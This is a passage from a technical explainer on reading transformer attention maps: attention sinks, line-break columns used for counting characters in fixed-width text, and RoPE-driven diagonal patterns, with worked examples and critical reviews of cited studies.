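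The cause was the MLP in layer 22. Wong and colleagues compared the vectors of 75 such tokens with the vector of BOS and found that the similarity was low at the MLP's input and almost complete at its output. They then sent each of the main directions in which the inputs varied through the MLP separately. Different inputs led to the same output direction, that of BOS. In effect, this MLP gives selected tokens the property that makes BOS a sink. The selection happens earlier, since the future sinks already formed a cluster apart from other uninformative tokens by layer 19.

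These secondary sinks draw less attention than BOS and last between 2 and 22 layers. Sinks tend to be stronger and last for more layers when the MLP writes a vector with a larger norm. They appear around the depth where the BOS column is weakest, so Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for it. The overlap in depth is consistent with this but doesn't show that one causes the other.

It is less clear how common secondary sinks are. Wong and colleagues tested 11 model families and list six that have them, all Qwen or QwQ models. DeepSeek-14B, their main example, is missing from that list. They also searched automatically for tokens whose vectors resemble that of BOS, a method that would miss a late sink that works in some other way. It is not yet known how secondary sinks affect the generated text.

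You can recognise one on a map by following the same token through several layers. If its column is missing in layer 20 and bright in layer 25, the surrounding words are unlikely to explain the change, because the text is the same in both layers.

### What sinks are for

The no-op account treats the sink as a harmless resting place for a head that has nothing to retrieve. Barbero and colleagues add a reason why a network would benefit from many resting heads. Attention mixes information between tokens, and after dozens of layers of mixing their vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A sink slows this down. Their argument rests on a limit to how strongly a change in token *i* can affect token *j* after *L* layers:

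$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

Here *v* is a token's vector, *C* is a constant, and the sum covers every route of *L* steps from *i* to *j*. Each ᾱ is the attention along one step, summed over the heads, with an extra term for a token that keeps its own vector. For example, a route of two steps with an attention of 0.2 each contributes 0.04. If a sink receives 90% of the attention in every row, each step shrinks to 0.02 and the route contributes 0.0004. The formula gives only an upper limit, and its derivation ignores how a change affects the attention weights.

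The experiments are consistent with this. When Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in a text for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through the model when BOS was removed. This comparison has the weakness already described, since removing BOS may disrupt the model in other ways. In their training runs, which avoid this problem, models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer texts had progressively more, with comparable loss. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token over 0.8 of their attention rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% at 70B and 78% at 405B.

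However, these results don't distinguish between the mixing and resting-place accounts. A longer text also has more irrelevant tokens, whose small attention weights add up, so a sink is more useful for an idle head. The two accounts are largely compatible, because idle heads slow the mixing.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a different mechanism, which they call "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens and tags them by adding the same large signal to each. Later layers can use this tag to identify which tokens belong together. They illustrate this with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator, so the answer for 7, 3, [SEP], 4, 8 is 6. In the first layer, 4 and 8 attend almost entirely to [SEP] and receive its tag. In the second, the last token attends evenly to the tagged tokens, which averages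 their numbers.

The evidence from a real model is more limited. Zhang and colleagues found two sinks in one head of Phi-3 Medium, and the tokens' outputs were grouped by the sink they attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17. They also compared ways of shrinking the model by half. Methods that destroyed some sinks did worse than one that preserved them, and the gap widened with more worked examples in the prompt. But shrinking a model changes much besides its sinks, so the loss of sinks may not explain the gap. The theorem gives one setting of the weights that uses a sink to do the averaging, but it doesn't show that other solutions must use one.

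The tagging account would conflict with the no-op account if both were about the same columns, but Zhang and colleagues apply tagging to sinks later in the text and accept the no-op account for the first token. To tell which account fits a given column, one has to look at the value that the head copies from the sink. If the value is negligible, or replacing it makes no difference, the column can't be tagging anything. Two heads that Ruscio and colleagues examined in Qwen-2.5-3B gave nearly all their attention to the first token, and their output still varied with the word there. So such a head can pass on a signal, although the experiment reveals little about the signal's size, because the prompts differed only in their first word.

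The idea that the first token stores a summary of the text is easier to rule out, because that token can't attend to anything that follows it. When Ruscio and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the topic from the vectors at the strongest sinks, its accuracy was no higher than roughly chance.

A column may also exist without having a function. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training a softmax tends to push attention onto a few tokens in any case, and that sinks can be a by-product. Sun and colleagues found that sinks and massive activations can be suppressed separately without making the model worse at predicting text. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that language modelling requires sinks, but models may still use them when they are available.

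### Sinks in translation models

Translation models of the older encoder-decoder type have a second kind of attention map, with tokens of the translation as rows and tokens of the source sentence as columns. People often read these maps as showing which source word each translated word comes from. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, examined them in NLLB-200, a Meta model for 200 languages, using 1,000 English sentences and four African target languages. Special tokens, especially the end-of-sentence token, received 78% to 87% of the attention, while words and word pieces received 9% to 17%. If attention were spread evenly over an average sentence of about 22 tokens, each token would receive less than 5%.

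Mutisya and Mugane argue that these sinks depend on the token's identity, unlike a sink at the first position. This is plausible because every source sentence contains the end token. But the end token always comes last and they didn't try moving it, so they can't separate the effect of identity from that of position. Appearing in every sentence also isn't enough to make a token a sink, since the language tag always appears too and got about 2% of the attention.

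They delete the columns of special tokens, language tags and punctuation, then rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This brings out a diagonal where the word orders of the two languages agree. As with a deleted first column, rescaling magnifies the remaining weights, in this case by a factor of six to eleven on average. That factor is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports that words receive 30–35% of the attention, which would imply a factor of about three.

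### Models without a sink

If sinks exist because a head can't otherwise do nothing, a model with a proper off switch shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In the simplest version, each head multiplies its output at token *i* by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g_i \sum_{j \le i} A(i,j)\, W_O W_V x_j, \qquad g_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i)$$

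The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the model learns the vector *w* for each head. With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The models also improved slightly. In a 15-billion-parameter model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 6.03 to 5.79 with this simple gate and to 5.76 with a separate gate for every entry of the output.

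This is the best evidence that first-token columns come largely from the need to switch heads off. It supports the resting-place and brake-on-mixing explanations about equally, because a closed gate both switches a head off and limits mixing. The better predictions don't prove that sinks were harmful, since Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra flexibility that a gate gives the head.

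The other main design is the learned logit in gpt-oss, which is *s* in this formula:

$$A(i,j) = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\exp(s) + \sum_{k \le i} \exp(\ell_{ik})}$$

In the row for "Rain fell." and a line break, the exponentials summed to 11.48. Setting *s* = 3 raises the denominator to 31.57, which reduces the share of "Rain" from 0.64 to 0.23 and leaves 0.64 of the attention assigned to no token.

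Kiya and colleagues name Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as recent models designed to reduce sinks. Softpick, which replaces the softmax with a function that needs no sink, came close to the softmax in small models but falls behind as models grow, according to *Underscoring the Problem* (2026). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) added Qiu and colleagues' gates to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by further training and reports better results with its own method, though those gates were designed for training from the start. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 200 studies, still lists efficient adaptation of existing models as an open problem.

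Maps from these newer models have to be read differently. In a model with a learned logit, a row is idle when its visible shares sum to well below 1. With gating, the map can't show which rows are idle. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the gate acts after the softmax and leaves it unchanged. Every row therefore still sums to 1. A row may have 0.70 on one word while its gate is at 0.02, in which case the head passes on only 0.014 of that word's value. Reading such a map requires the gate values as well.

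## Reading columns at line breaks

A bright bar at a line break can be an attention sink. But a line break also marks the end of a line, and a model needs that information to wrap text or track table rows. People call several different shapes "a bar at the line break", so it helps to check where the bar starts and stops before explaining it.

### Three shapes

The example text has four lines of five tokens each, and the last token of each line is a line break, so the breaks are tokens 5, 10, 15 and 20. The maps below omit the first five rows because those tokens have no earlier break to attend to. A hash (#) marks a large share of attention on a line break.

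```
      full column           latest break          break to break
 6    ....#.                ....#.                ......
 7    ....#..               ....#..               .......
 8    ....#...              ....#...              ........
 9    ....#....             ....#....             .........
10 ⏎  ....#.....            ....#.....            ....#.....
11    ....#......           .........#.           ...........
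12    ....#.......          .........#..          ............
13    ....#........         .........#...         .............
14    ....#.........        .........#....        ..............
15 ⏎  ....#..........       .........#.....       .........#.....
16    ....#...........      ..............#.      ................
17    ....#............     ..............#..     .................
18    ....#.............    ..............#...    ..................
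19    ....#..............   ..............#....   ...................
20 ⏎  ....#...............  ..............#.....  ..............#.....
```

In the first map, every later token attends to the break at token 5. In the second, each token attends to the latest earlier break, so the column at token 5 stops at row 10 and a new column starts at row 11. In the third, only line breaks attend to earlier line breaks, so the map shows just three points. These points are also the bottom ends of the short columns in the second map, so anyone who plots only the line-break rows can't tell the second and third heads apart.

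The third shape is easy to mistake for a positional pattern. Tokens 10, 15 and 20 all attend five places back, so their points lie on one diagonal. A head that always attends five tokens back would have a point in every row from 6 to 20, but a small image of a long text with short lines can blur separate points into a line. The diagonal score can also mislead. If each of the three points holds all the attention in its row, the average along the diagonal is 3/15, or 0.20, compared with 0.088 for a uniform head. That is 2.3 times the even share, which looks like a modest preference for five tokens back. A head that did have this preference could score up to 11.4 times the even share.

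Lines of unequal length remove the confusion. With lines of 4, 7, 3 and 6 tokens, the breaks are at tokens 4, 11, 14 and 20. The same head now attends 7, 3 and 6 places back, and its score at offset 5 drops to zero. Lines of ordinary prose usually differ in token count, even when a program wraps them to a fixed width, because the number of characters per token varies. Tables and log files are more likely to cause the confusion, since their rows often have exactly the same number of tokens.

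Three kinds of mechanism could produce these shapes. The break may be a sink, which receives attention from heads that are idle on the current input. It may be a store, whose vector holds information about the preceding line or sentence that later tokens retrieve by attending to it. Or it may be a reference point from which the model measures distance.

| Shape | Main candidates |
|---|---|
| Full column at the first break only | Sink |
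| Full columns at many breaks | Sinks, or stores that later lines use |
| Columns that stop at the next break | Reference point for counting, or store of the line just finished |
| Points from break to break | Measuring the length of a line, or comparing lines |

### The first break as a sink

The best-documented full column is in LLaMA2-7B. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024) ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens through this and other models to find the tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, these were the first token of the text and the first token that was a full stop or line break. From layer 3 on, most attention went to these two tokens. A map of this model can therefore have a full column at the first line break and nothing comparable at later ones. If the column served to retrieve a line's contents, we would expect one at later line breaks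 too.

Sun and colleagues then overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting four numbers to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over other texts changed almost nothing. So the model doesn't work without these values, but they can be the same for every text. The head also copies nearly constant information from the sinks. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", every token received almost the same contribution from "Summer" and the first full stop together. That example has no line break, so applying the conclusion to line breaks relies on their having the same massive activations as full stops.

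The line-break column doesn't appear reliably in other models, even within the same family. LLaMA2-13B had massive activations only at the first token. LLaMA2-70B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 had them at various delimiters and at words with little meaning, such as "and". Sun and colleagues suggest that a model loses little useful information by overwriting such tokens, but would lose more by overwriting a noun.

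A line break or full stop may also substitute for a missing BOS token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B without BOS has massive activations at the first full stop and none at the first token, which fits Kiya and colleagues' finding that this model has almost no first-token sink. Putting BOS at the start removed the massive activations from the full stop, while inserting it after the full stop left them on both tokens. The experiment only covered full stops, but the same check works for a line break. If the line break's column disappears when BOS comes first, the line break was probably substituting for BOS.

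Line breaks are also among the secondary sinks that appear in middle layers. Wong and colleagues found that line breaks made up 20% of these sinks in Qwen3-14B, and the digits "1" and "0" another 24%. They used mathematics texts, which are full of digits and line breaks, so we can't tell whether a line break is especially likely to become a sink without knowing how common each token was.

Su and colleagues list strong delimiters among the uninformative tokens that become sinks in language models. Whether a particular line break is uninformative depends on the contents of its vector, which the map doesn't show.

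### Line breaks as stores

Some of the most direct evidence about line breaks comes from code. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor Attention, Small Cache*, ran four code models on three sets of programming problems and recorded which token received the most attention, excluding the sinks at the start. A line break ranked first in 91% of cases in CodeGen-2B and 78% in CodeLlama-7B, but in only 32% and 25% in two smaller models. The paper describes the 78% as the share of attention on line breaks, but its table reports how often a line break ranked first.

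Zhang and colleagues reason that a line break by itself is useless for predicting code, so the models must have compressed each line into it. The same reasoning would imply that BOS stores information. An attention sink could also explain part of the result more simply. Meta built CodeLlama-7B on Llama 2 7B, which has a sink at the first full stop or line break. This sink can come too late in a text to count as one of the starting tokens. If it falls on a line break, the line break would rank first in many rows because of that single column.

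They then trained models with an artificial summary token for each line. These models needed about 30% of the usual memory for keys and values, and their scores on three coding tests were between 97% and 110% of the original models' scores. Models can evidently learn to work from one summary per line, but they may not have been doing so before this training.

Other studies examine what the vectors contain, though mostly for punctuation in general. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, neither of which singles out line breaks. First, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors of a single token. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, it worked best on punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst on nouns. They also deleted punctuation from test questions, which lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy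 from 43.0% to 41.9% on a general knowledge test and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test with long texts. They take the drop as evidence that punctuation stores context, but text without punctuation is also unfamiliar and sometimes ambiguous, which would lower accuracy anyway.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, use a better test that moves information without changing the words. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on small logic puzzles with the answers true, false and unknown. They then copied the vector at the full stop after "Ben is purple" in one puzzle to the full stop after "Dave is nice" in another. If the full stop holds the sentence's information, the model should now be able to answer questions about Ben. At layer 4, DeepSeek gave the answer that fits the transferred sentence about 60% of the time, compared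 with about 20% at other layers. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, but there was little effect in Gemma.

A second experiment set vectors to zero. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model could still answer the puzzles when only the vectors at full stops and question marks were kept, and it failed when those were zeroed. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. This result is less convincing because in GPT-2's later layers the question mark alone accounts for it, and that is the last token of the prompt. If the model gives its answer at that token, zeroing the vector there destroys the answer regardless of what the vector had stored about the puzzle.

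The swap shows that a full stop can hold information about its sentence in some models, at some layers. The result may not apply to line breaks in wrapped text, which often fall mid-sentence, before there is a complete thought to summarise. In Llama 3, a full stop and the line break after it often share a token, so their roles can be hard to separate.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for information about the next paragraph in a model's vectors at paragraph breaks. They copied Llama-3.2-3B's vectors at a paragraph break into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue from there. The table gives the average similarity between the generated text and the real next paragraph.

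| What the model had to go on | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Vectors from the paragraph break | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

The break's vectors therefore carried a little less information than five tokens of the real paragraph. To find out where this information first appears, Pochinkov and colleagues switched to Gemma-2-9B, which treats the full stop and the paragraph break as separate tokens. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic rose from 0.12 before the break to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The rise is partly expected, because at the break the model has to predict how the next paragraph starts. In further experiments, the break itself caused the model to plan the next paragraph only in some cases.

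In an experiment that mixed layers from two different prompts in a 42-layer model, layers 25 to 35 had the most influence on the next paragraph, and earlier layers had little. A column in layer 5 is therefore unlikely to show later tokens retrieving information about the next paragraph. It is also unclear whether later tokens retrieve this information from the break at all, since the model could recompute it from the text.

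Poetry offers a sharper test, because the line break might store one specific word, the rhyme that ends the next line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) searched for this word in open Gemma and Llama models with a tool that splits a model's internal state into separate features. Features pointing to the upcoming rhyme were no more common at line breaks than mid-line (0.00% against 0.28% in Gemma, and 1.02% against 2.06% in Llama). Interventions at the line breaks had no effect, but the same kind of intervention worked at the last token of the prompt. The count used one prompt per setup, and it would miss a plan stored in features whose outputs don't resemble rhyme words.

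There is much firmer evidence for a humbler piece of stored information, the length of the line that the break ends.

### Line breaks as a reference for counting

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Old emails, scanned articles and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of token numbers, with no character counts.

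The experiments used ordinary prose with its line breaks removed and the text wrapped again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At a width of 40, the first line of the Gettysburg Address is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding a space and "fathers" would make 42, so the line must end. To predict the line break, the model has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line, at every width.

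#### Counting from the last break

The count starts in the first layer, where several heads use the previous line break as a temporary sink. Each head attends to the break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. For example, one head attends to the break for about the first four tokens of a line, then to roughly the most recent four to eight tokens.

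This lets the head measure distance without adding anything up. Suppose the head attends to the break for the first four tokens of a line, then to the most recent eight tokens, and a token averages four characters. If the head attends to the break, the current token must be near the start of the line, and the head writes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If the break receives no attention, the current token must be at least 12 tokens into the line, and the head writes about 12 × 4 = 48. The head adjusts the estimate up or down when the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

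One such head gives only a crude estimate of the character count. Other heads switch away from the break at different distances, and their combined outputs give a finer estimate. Five heads in the first layer together explained 93% of the variation in the character count, and 11 heads across the first two layers explained 97%. The second-layer heads work in much the same way as the first-layer heads, but they can also use the first layer's estimate.

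Attention to a sink normally means that a head is inactive, but in these heads it carries part of the count. The line break is therefore both a sink and a reference point.

#### Detecting the edge

At each line break, the model also records how long the line was. Luger and colleagues describe a head that does this by attending from one break to the previous break, using estimates from the counting heads in the layer before. The head also has other functions. A head of this kind produces the third shape in the worked grid.

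The model then compares the current count *i*, held at the current token, with the line width *k*, held at the break. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads make this comparison in their QK circuit. The query comes from the current token and the key from the break, so a large logit can indicate that *i* and *k* are in the relation the head detects.

If the model stored each number simply as the length of a vector, the product of query and key would keep growing with the count and wouldn't peak near the edge. The model instead stores counts along a curve, so that each count has its own direction. In a simplified version with two dimensions, a count of *i* is an angle of θ*i*. The head's weights rotate the query by a further fixed amount, equivalent to ε characters, before comparing it with the key:

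$$\ell \;\propto\; \cos\big(\theta\,(i+\varepsilon-k)\big)$$

The logit is largest when *k* − *i* = ε, that is, when ε characters remain. With a width of 40 and an ε of 5, the peak is at 35 characters. With a width of 60, the same weights produce a peak at 55. RoPE similarly uses rotation to make logits depend on distance in tokens, but here the model has learned to do this for distance in characters. The actual character-count curve twists through about six dimensions, which lets the model tell neighbouring counts apart better than a plain circle would.

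The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous because it rises and then falls as the number of remaining characters changes. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads with different values of ε, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances.

On a map, these heads show strong attention in different parts of the same column. The schematic below, with the column laid on its side, shows which tokens in a line of 11 tokens and a break attend strongly to the previous break.

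```
token in the line    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11  ⏎
counting head        #  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
boundary head        .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  .
line-width head      .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #
```

The first two heads are hard to tell apart in short lines, where a counting head may attend to the break until the line ends and produce the "latest break" shape. Longer lines show the difference. Averaging the three heads would give a column with a gap in the middle, which matches none of them.

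In later layers, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict. In one test prompt, the line had 42 characters and the width was 50, so the natural continuation, " aluminum.", needed 10 characters when only 8 remained. Some features activate only when the next word is too long for the space, and they raise the probability of a line break. The model represents the two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a token that should be a line break above one that shouldn't in 91% of pairs.

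#### What the interventions showed

Finding a count in the model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by erasing the six dimensions that hold the character count in an early layer. For comparison, they also erased six random dimensions. Erasing the count dimensions made prediction much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed it otherwise.

Next, instead of erasing the model's count, they replaced it with the average vector for other counts at the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt, in three neighbouring early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they replaced only the six dimensions. Erasing or changing the estimate of remaining characters, which takes up two dimensions later in the process, had similar effects. These results are strong evidence that the counts drive the line breaks, but weaker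 evidence about any particular attention weight, because the interventions changed vectors and did not test the maps' role.

A third experiment involves attention more directly. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the string `@@`. In records of code changes, this string comes before the text of a line, so it makes sense to start counting after it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line length the same, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break.

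To check that this wasn't just the effect of inserting nonsense, they tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly code symbols and delimiters, such as `>>` and `}}`. Strings that drew more attention away from the break also tended to lower the probability more. This is a correlation, and an inserted string can also affect the prediction in other ways, such as by making the text look like code.

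Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. It could use the longest line or favour recent ones. They also didn't study how it adapts when the width changes within a document. Their full account covers only one model. Other models, including a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, can also predict line breaks in fixed-width text, but they may do it differently.

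The team didn't discover the mechanism by looking at attention maps. Their first attempts, which used probes and swapped activations, made little progress because the team didn't know to separate the character count from the line width, or that the model keeps the width only at line breaks. Near the end of a line, a boundary head's map shows a bright entry at a line break, but it doesn't show the character count or line width that produced that entry.

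The mechanism predicts how such maps should change when someone wraps the same text at a different width. If the lines grow from 40 to 60 characters, a counting head should still attend to the break for the same number of tokens at the start of each line. A boundary head's bright entries should move towards the new line end. A sink like LLaMA2-7B's should keep a full column at the first break or full stop, however long the lines are.

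## Reading diagonals at a fixed distance

Many heads produce a fixed-offset diagonal regardless of what the tokens are or where the lines end. RoPE makes this easy in most current models. GPT-2, which has no RoPE, also produces these diagonals, but less directly.

### Previous-token heads

The best-known case is the previous-token head, whose line lies directly below the main diagonal. In "dog bites man", this head copies information about "dog" into the position of "bites", so later layers can tell the sentence from "man bites dog". It also helps with words that the tokenizer has split. If "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph", the head copies information about "R" into the position of "alph", and the next layers can treat the two pieces as a name. Induction heads rely on the same copied information to continue repeated text.

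Some heads follow this pattern more strictly than others. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads have their highest average attention on the diagonal one place back, but most of them also attend to many other positions. Head 11 of layer 4, which Vig and Belinkov picked out for its unvarying map, follows the pattern most strictly by far. The average attention on its second-strongest diagonal is only 1% of that on its strongest. The figure is 18% for the next strictest, head 6 of layer 5, and 33% for head 2 of layer 2 and head 3 of layer 3. A head's score for its strongest diagonal is therefore more useful when given with the score for its second-strongest.

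An intervention on head 11 shows that later layers use what it copies. When a prompt asks GPT-2 to repeat " ninja turtle pirate" and the reply so far is " ninja", the model gives " turtle" a probability of 99%. If we redirect the head so that " pirate" in the original phrase attends to " ninja", and double the head's output, " pirate" gets 65% and " turtle" 26%. The head normally marks " turtle" as the word that follows " ninja", and the intervention puts this mark on " pirate". Doubling the output exaggerates how much the model depends on this head.

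### How rotation produces a diagonal

To see how RoPE's rotation leads to a bright line, we can think of each two-number pair in a query or key as an arrow. Before rotation, the query's arrow points at some angle α and the key's at β. If the pair turns by θ per token, the arrows of a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* end up at α + θ*i* and β + θ*j*. Their dot product is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, which is θ(*i* − *j*) + α − β. Adding up all the pairs gives the logit:

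$$\ell_{ij} = \sum_{m=0}^{d/2-1} a_m \cos\big(\theta_m (i-j) + \varphi_m\big)$$

Here *a<sub>m</sub>* is the product of the two lengths, divided by √*d*, and φ<sub>m</sub> is α − β for pair *m*. Both normally depend on the two tokens, which is how content affects the logit. But if a head's queries are the same at every token, and so are its keys, *a<sub>m</sub>* and φ<sub>m</sub> are constant. The logit then depends only on the distance *i* − *j*, so it is the same for all entries along a diagonal.

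For the diagonal at distance Δ to be brighter than the rest, the head's strongest pairs must have φ<sub>m</sub> = −θ<sub>m</sub>Δ, so that their cosines all reach 1 at that distance. The head can learn these angles because its query and key weights can rotate each pair by any fixed angle. The table shows the cosines for an invented previous-token head with three pairs.

| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
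|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pair, 100° per token | −0.17 | 1.00 | −0.17 | −0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Medium pair, 40° per token | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| Slow pair, 5° per token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Sum before rounding | 1.59 | 3.00 | 1.59 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 1.93 |

If *a<sub>m</sub>* is 3 for every pair, the previous token gets about 69 times the attention of the current token, and about 25 times that of the token eight places back. The slow pair contributes almost nothing to these differences, since its cosine is nearly the same for all nearby tokens. The fast pair's cosine differs sharply between neighbouring tokens, but it also repeats, so it raises the score of the token eight places back almost as much as that of the previous one.

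In a real model, the speeds follow the formula θ<sub>m</sub> = *c*<sup>−2m/d</sup> radians per token, where *c* is a constant called the base. Qwen2.5-7B has a base of 1,000,000 and 64 pairs per head. Its fastest pair, pair 0, completes a turn every 6.3 tokens. Pair 20 takes 471 tokens, and pair 60 takes about 2.65 million.

### Diagonals in three RoPE models

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* tests this explanation on Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers cut 500 long prompts to 6,000 tokens each, ran them through each model, and averaged the attention along every diagonal. They left out the first four tokens because attention sinks there would distort the averages. A head passed at a given distance if its average attention at that distance was at least 0.1.

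A uniform head would score about 0.001 on prompts of this length, so a head needs a strong preference for a distance to pass the threshold, but the diagonal doesn't have to hold most of its attention. A head with 0.9 on BOS and 0.1 on the previous token would pass. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the last five tokens would pass at five distances, although its map shows a broad band instead of a thin line.

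All three models had heads that passed at distances below five. So many passed at distances 0, 1 and 2 that the paper lists only the first three for each. In Qwen2.5, for example, head 7 of layer 18 attends to the current token and head 3 of layer 1 attends two tokens back.

To test whether the diagonals depend on the text, the researchers replaced the prompts with 6,000 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Most of the heads kept more than half of their score, and scores were generally as high as on real text or higher. Random tokens have no grammar or topic, so this is good evidence that position produces the diagonals. The higher scores suggest that real text sometimes gives these heads something else to attend to, though an average over 6,000 rows doesn't show where.

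#### Nearly identical queries and keys

The derivation assumes that a head's queries and keys hardly differ between tokens, and the researchers checked this before applying the rotation. For each head, they measured the share of the queries' total squared length that lies along a single direction, and did the same for the keys. A share of 1 means that all the vectors lie along one line (rank one). Among heads with diagonals, the average share exceeded 0.9 for the queries or for the keys in every model, and it was lower among heads in general. Vector lengths also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean.

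These heads therefore nearly meet the formula's conditions. The formula needs both queries and keys to be constant, but the finding guarantees this for only one of the two. If the queries are constant and the keys vary somewhat, a few tokens will get extra attention in every row where they aren't masked, so the map will show faint columns crossing the diagonal.

The vectors in the residual stream differ a lot between tokens, so something must remove the differences. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the token vectors share a common component, and the heads' query and key weights pick up mostly this component. Qwen2.5 adds a learned constant to each query and key, and the researchers conclude that this constant is larger than the part that depends on the token. (One sentence in the paper gives the sizes the other way round, probably by mistake.) The researchers tested these explanations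 only in the first layer.

They also used the finding to simplify the query and key weights of heads that need few directions. With 6.5% of the query and key weights removed this way, Qwen2.5 scored 37.84 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 37.80 for the original model. With 9.5% removed, it scored 36.99.

#### Removing frequencies

To see which pairs matter most, the researchers divided the 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow groups and switched off the rotation for six pairs in one group at a time. The scores fell most for the fast pairs, a little for the medium pairs, and least for the slow pairs.

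Qwen2.5's result for the slow group was almost certain in advance. Even the fastest pair in that group needs over 50,000 tokens for a full turn, so it completes less than an eighth of one across a prompt. Switching off so little rotation can hardly change the logits. The medium pairs take between about 600 and 44,000 tokens per turn. They rotate too slowly to separate the previous token from the one before it, but they can lower the logits of tokens thousands of places back, which may explain their modest effect.

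The paper also proves that training a simplified two-layer model produces a previous-token head in the first layer if the token vectors share a common component and the cosines add up to a sharp peak. The proof covers only that model, which has no MLPs and learns a regression task rather than language.

In an induction circuit, only the previous-token head attends at a fixed distance of 1. The induction head, which matches repeated text, attends at a distance that depends on the gap between the copies. The paper's phrase describing the whole circuit as a special case of a diagonal at distance 1 can therefore mislead readers.

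#### Faint lines far from the main diagonal

Diagonals also exist at distances above 500, but they are about a hundred times weaker. To find them, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.001 and searched distances from 500 to 5,000. The heads they found in Qwen2.5 included head 7 of layer 0, at a distance of 937, and head 6 of layer 2, at 1,934. They also found such heads in Llama3, but none in Gemma. These diagonals also persisted on random tokens, and the heads again had nearly constant queries or keys.

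The paper describes the threshold of 0.001 as five times the baseline, using 0.0002, the even share in a row of 5,000 tokens. But the line at 937 also passes through shorter rows, where the even share is larger. A uniform head would average 0.00037 along the line, which makes the threshold 2.7 times the baseline. An excess of that size over hundreds of prompts is still a real preference, but it would not be visible in a map of a single text on a linear colour scale.

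The search skipped distances from 5 to 499 because attention in that range depends on both meaning and position, and the average can't separate them. Most table rows and lines of code repeat at these distances, so the study offers little help in interpreting a diagonal 40 tokens back.

### Conditions for other patterns

Yang and colleagues start from a weaker assumption. They don't need all queries to be alike, only each query to be close to the next one, and likewise for the keys. If we move one row down and one column to the right on the map, the distance between the two tokens stays the same, and so does the rotation between them. The logit can then change only through the small steps in the query and the key:

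$$|\ell_{i+1,\,j+1} - \ell_{ij}| \le C\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the largest step between neighbouring queries or keys, and *C* depends on their lengths. A similar argument gives conditions for columns and repeating patterns.

| Pattern | Queries | Keys | Dominant pair |
|---|---|---|---|
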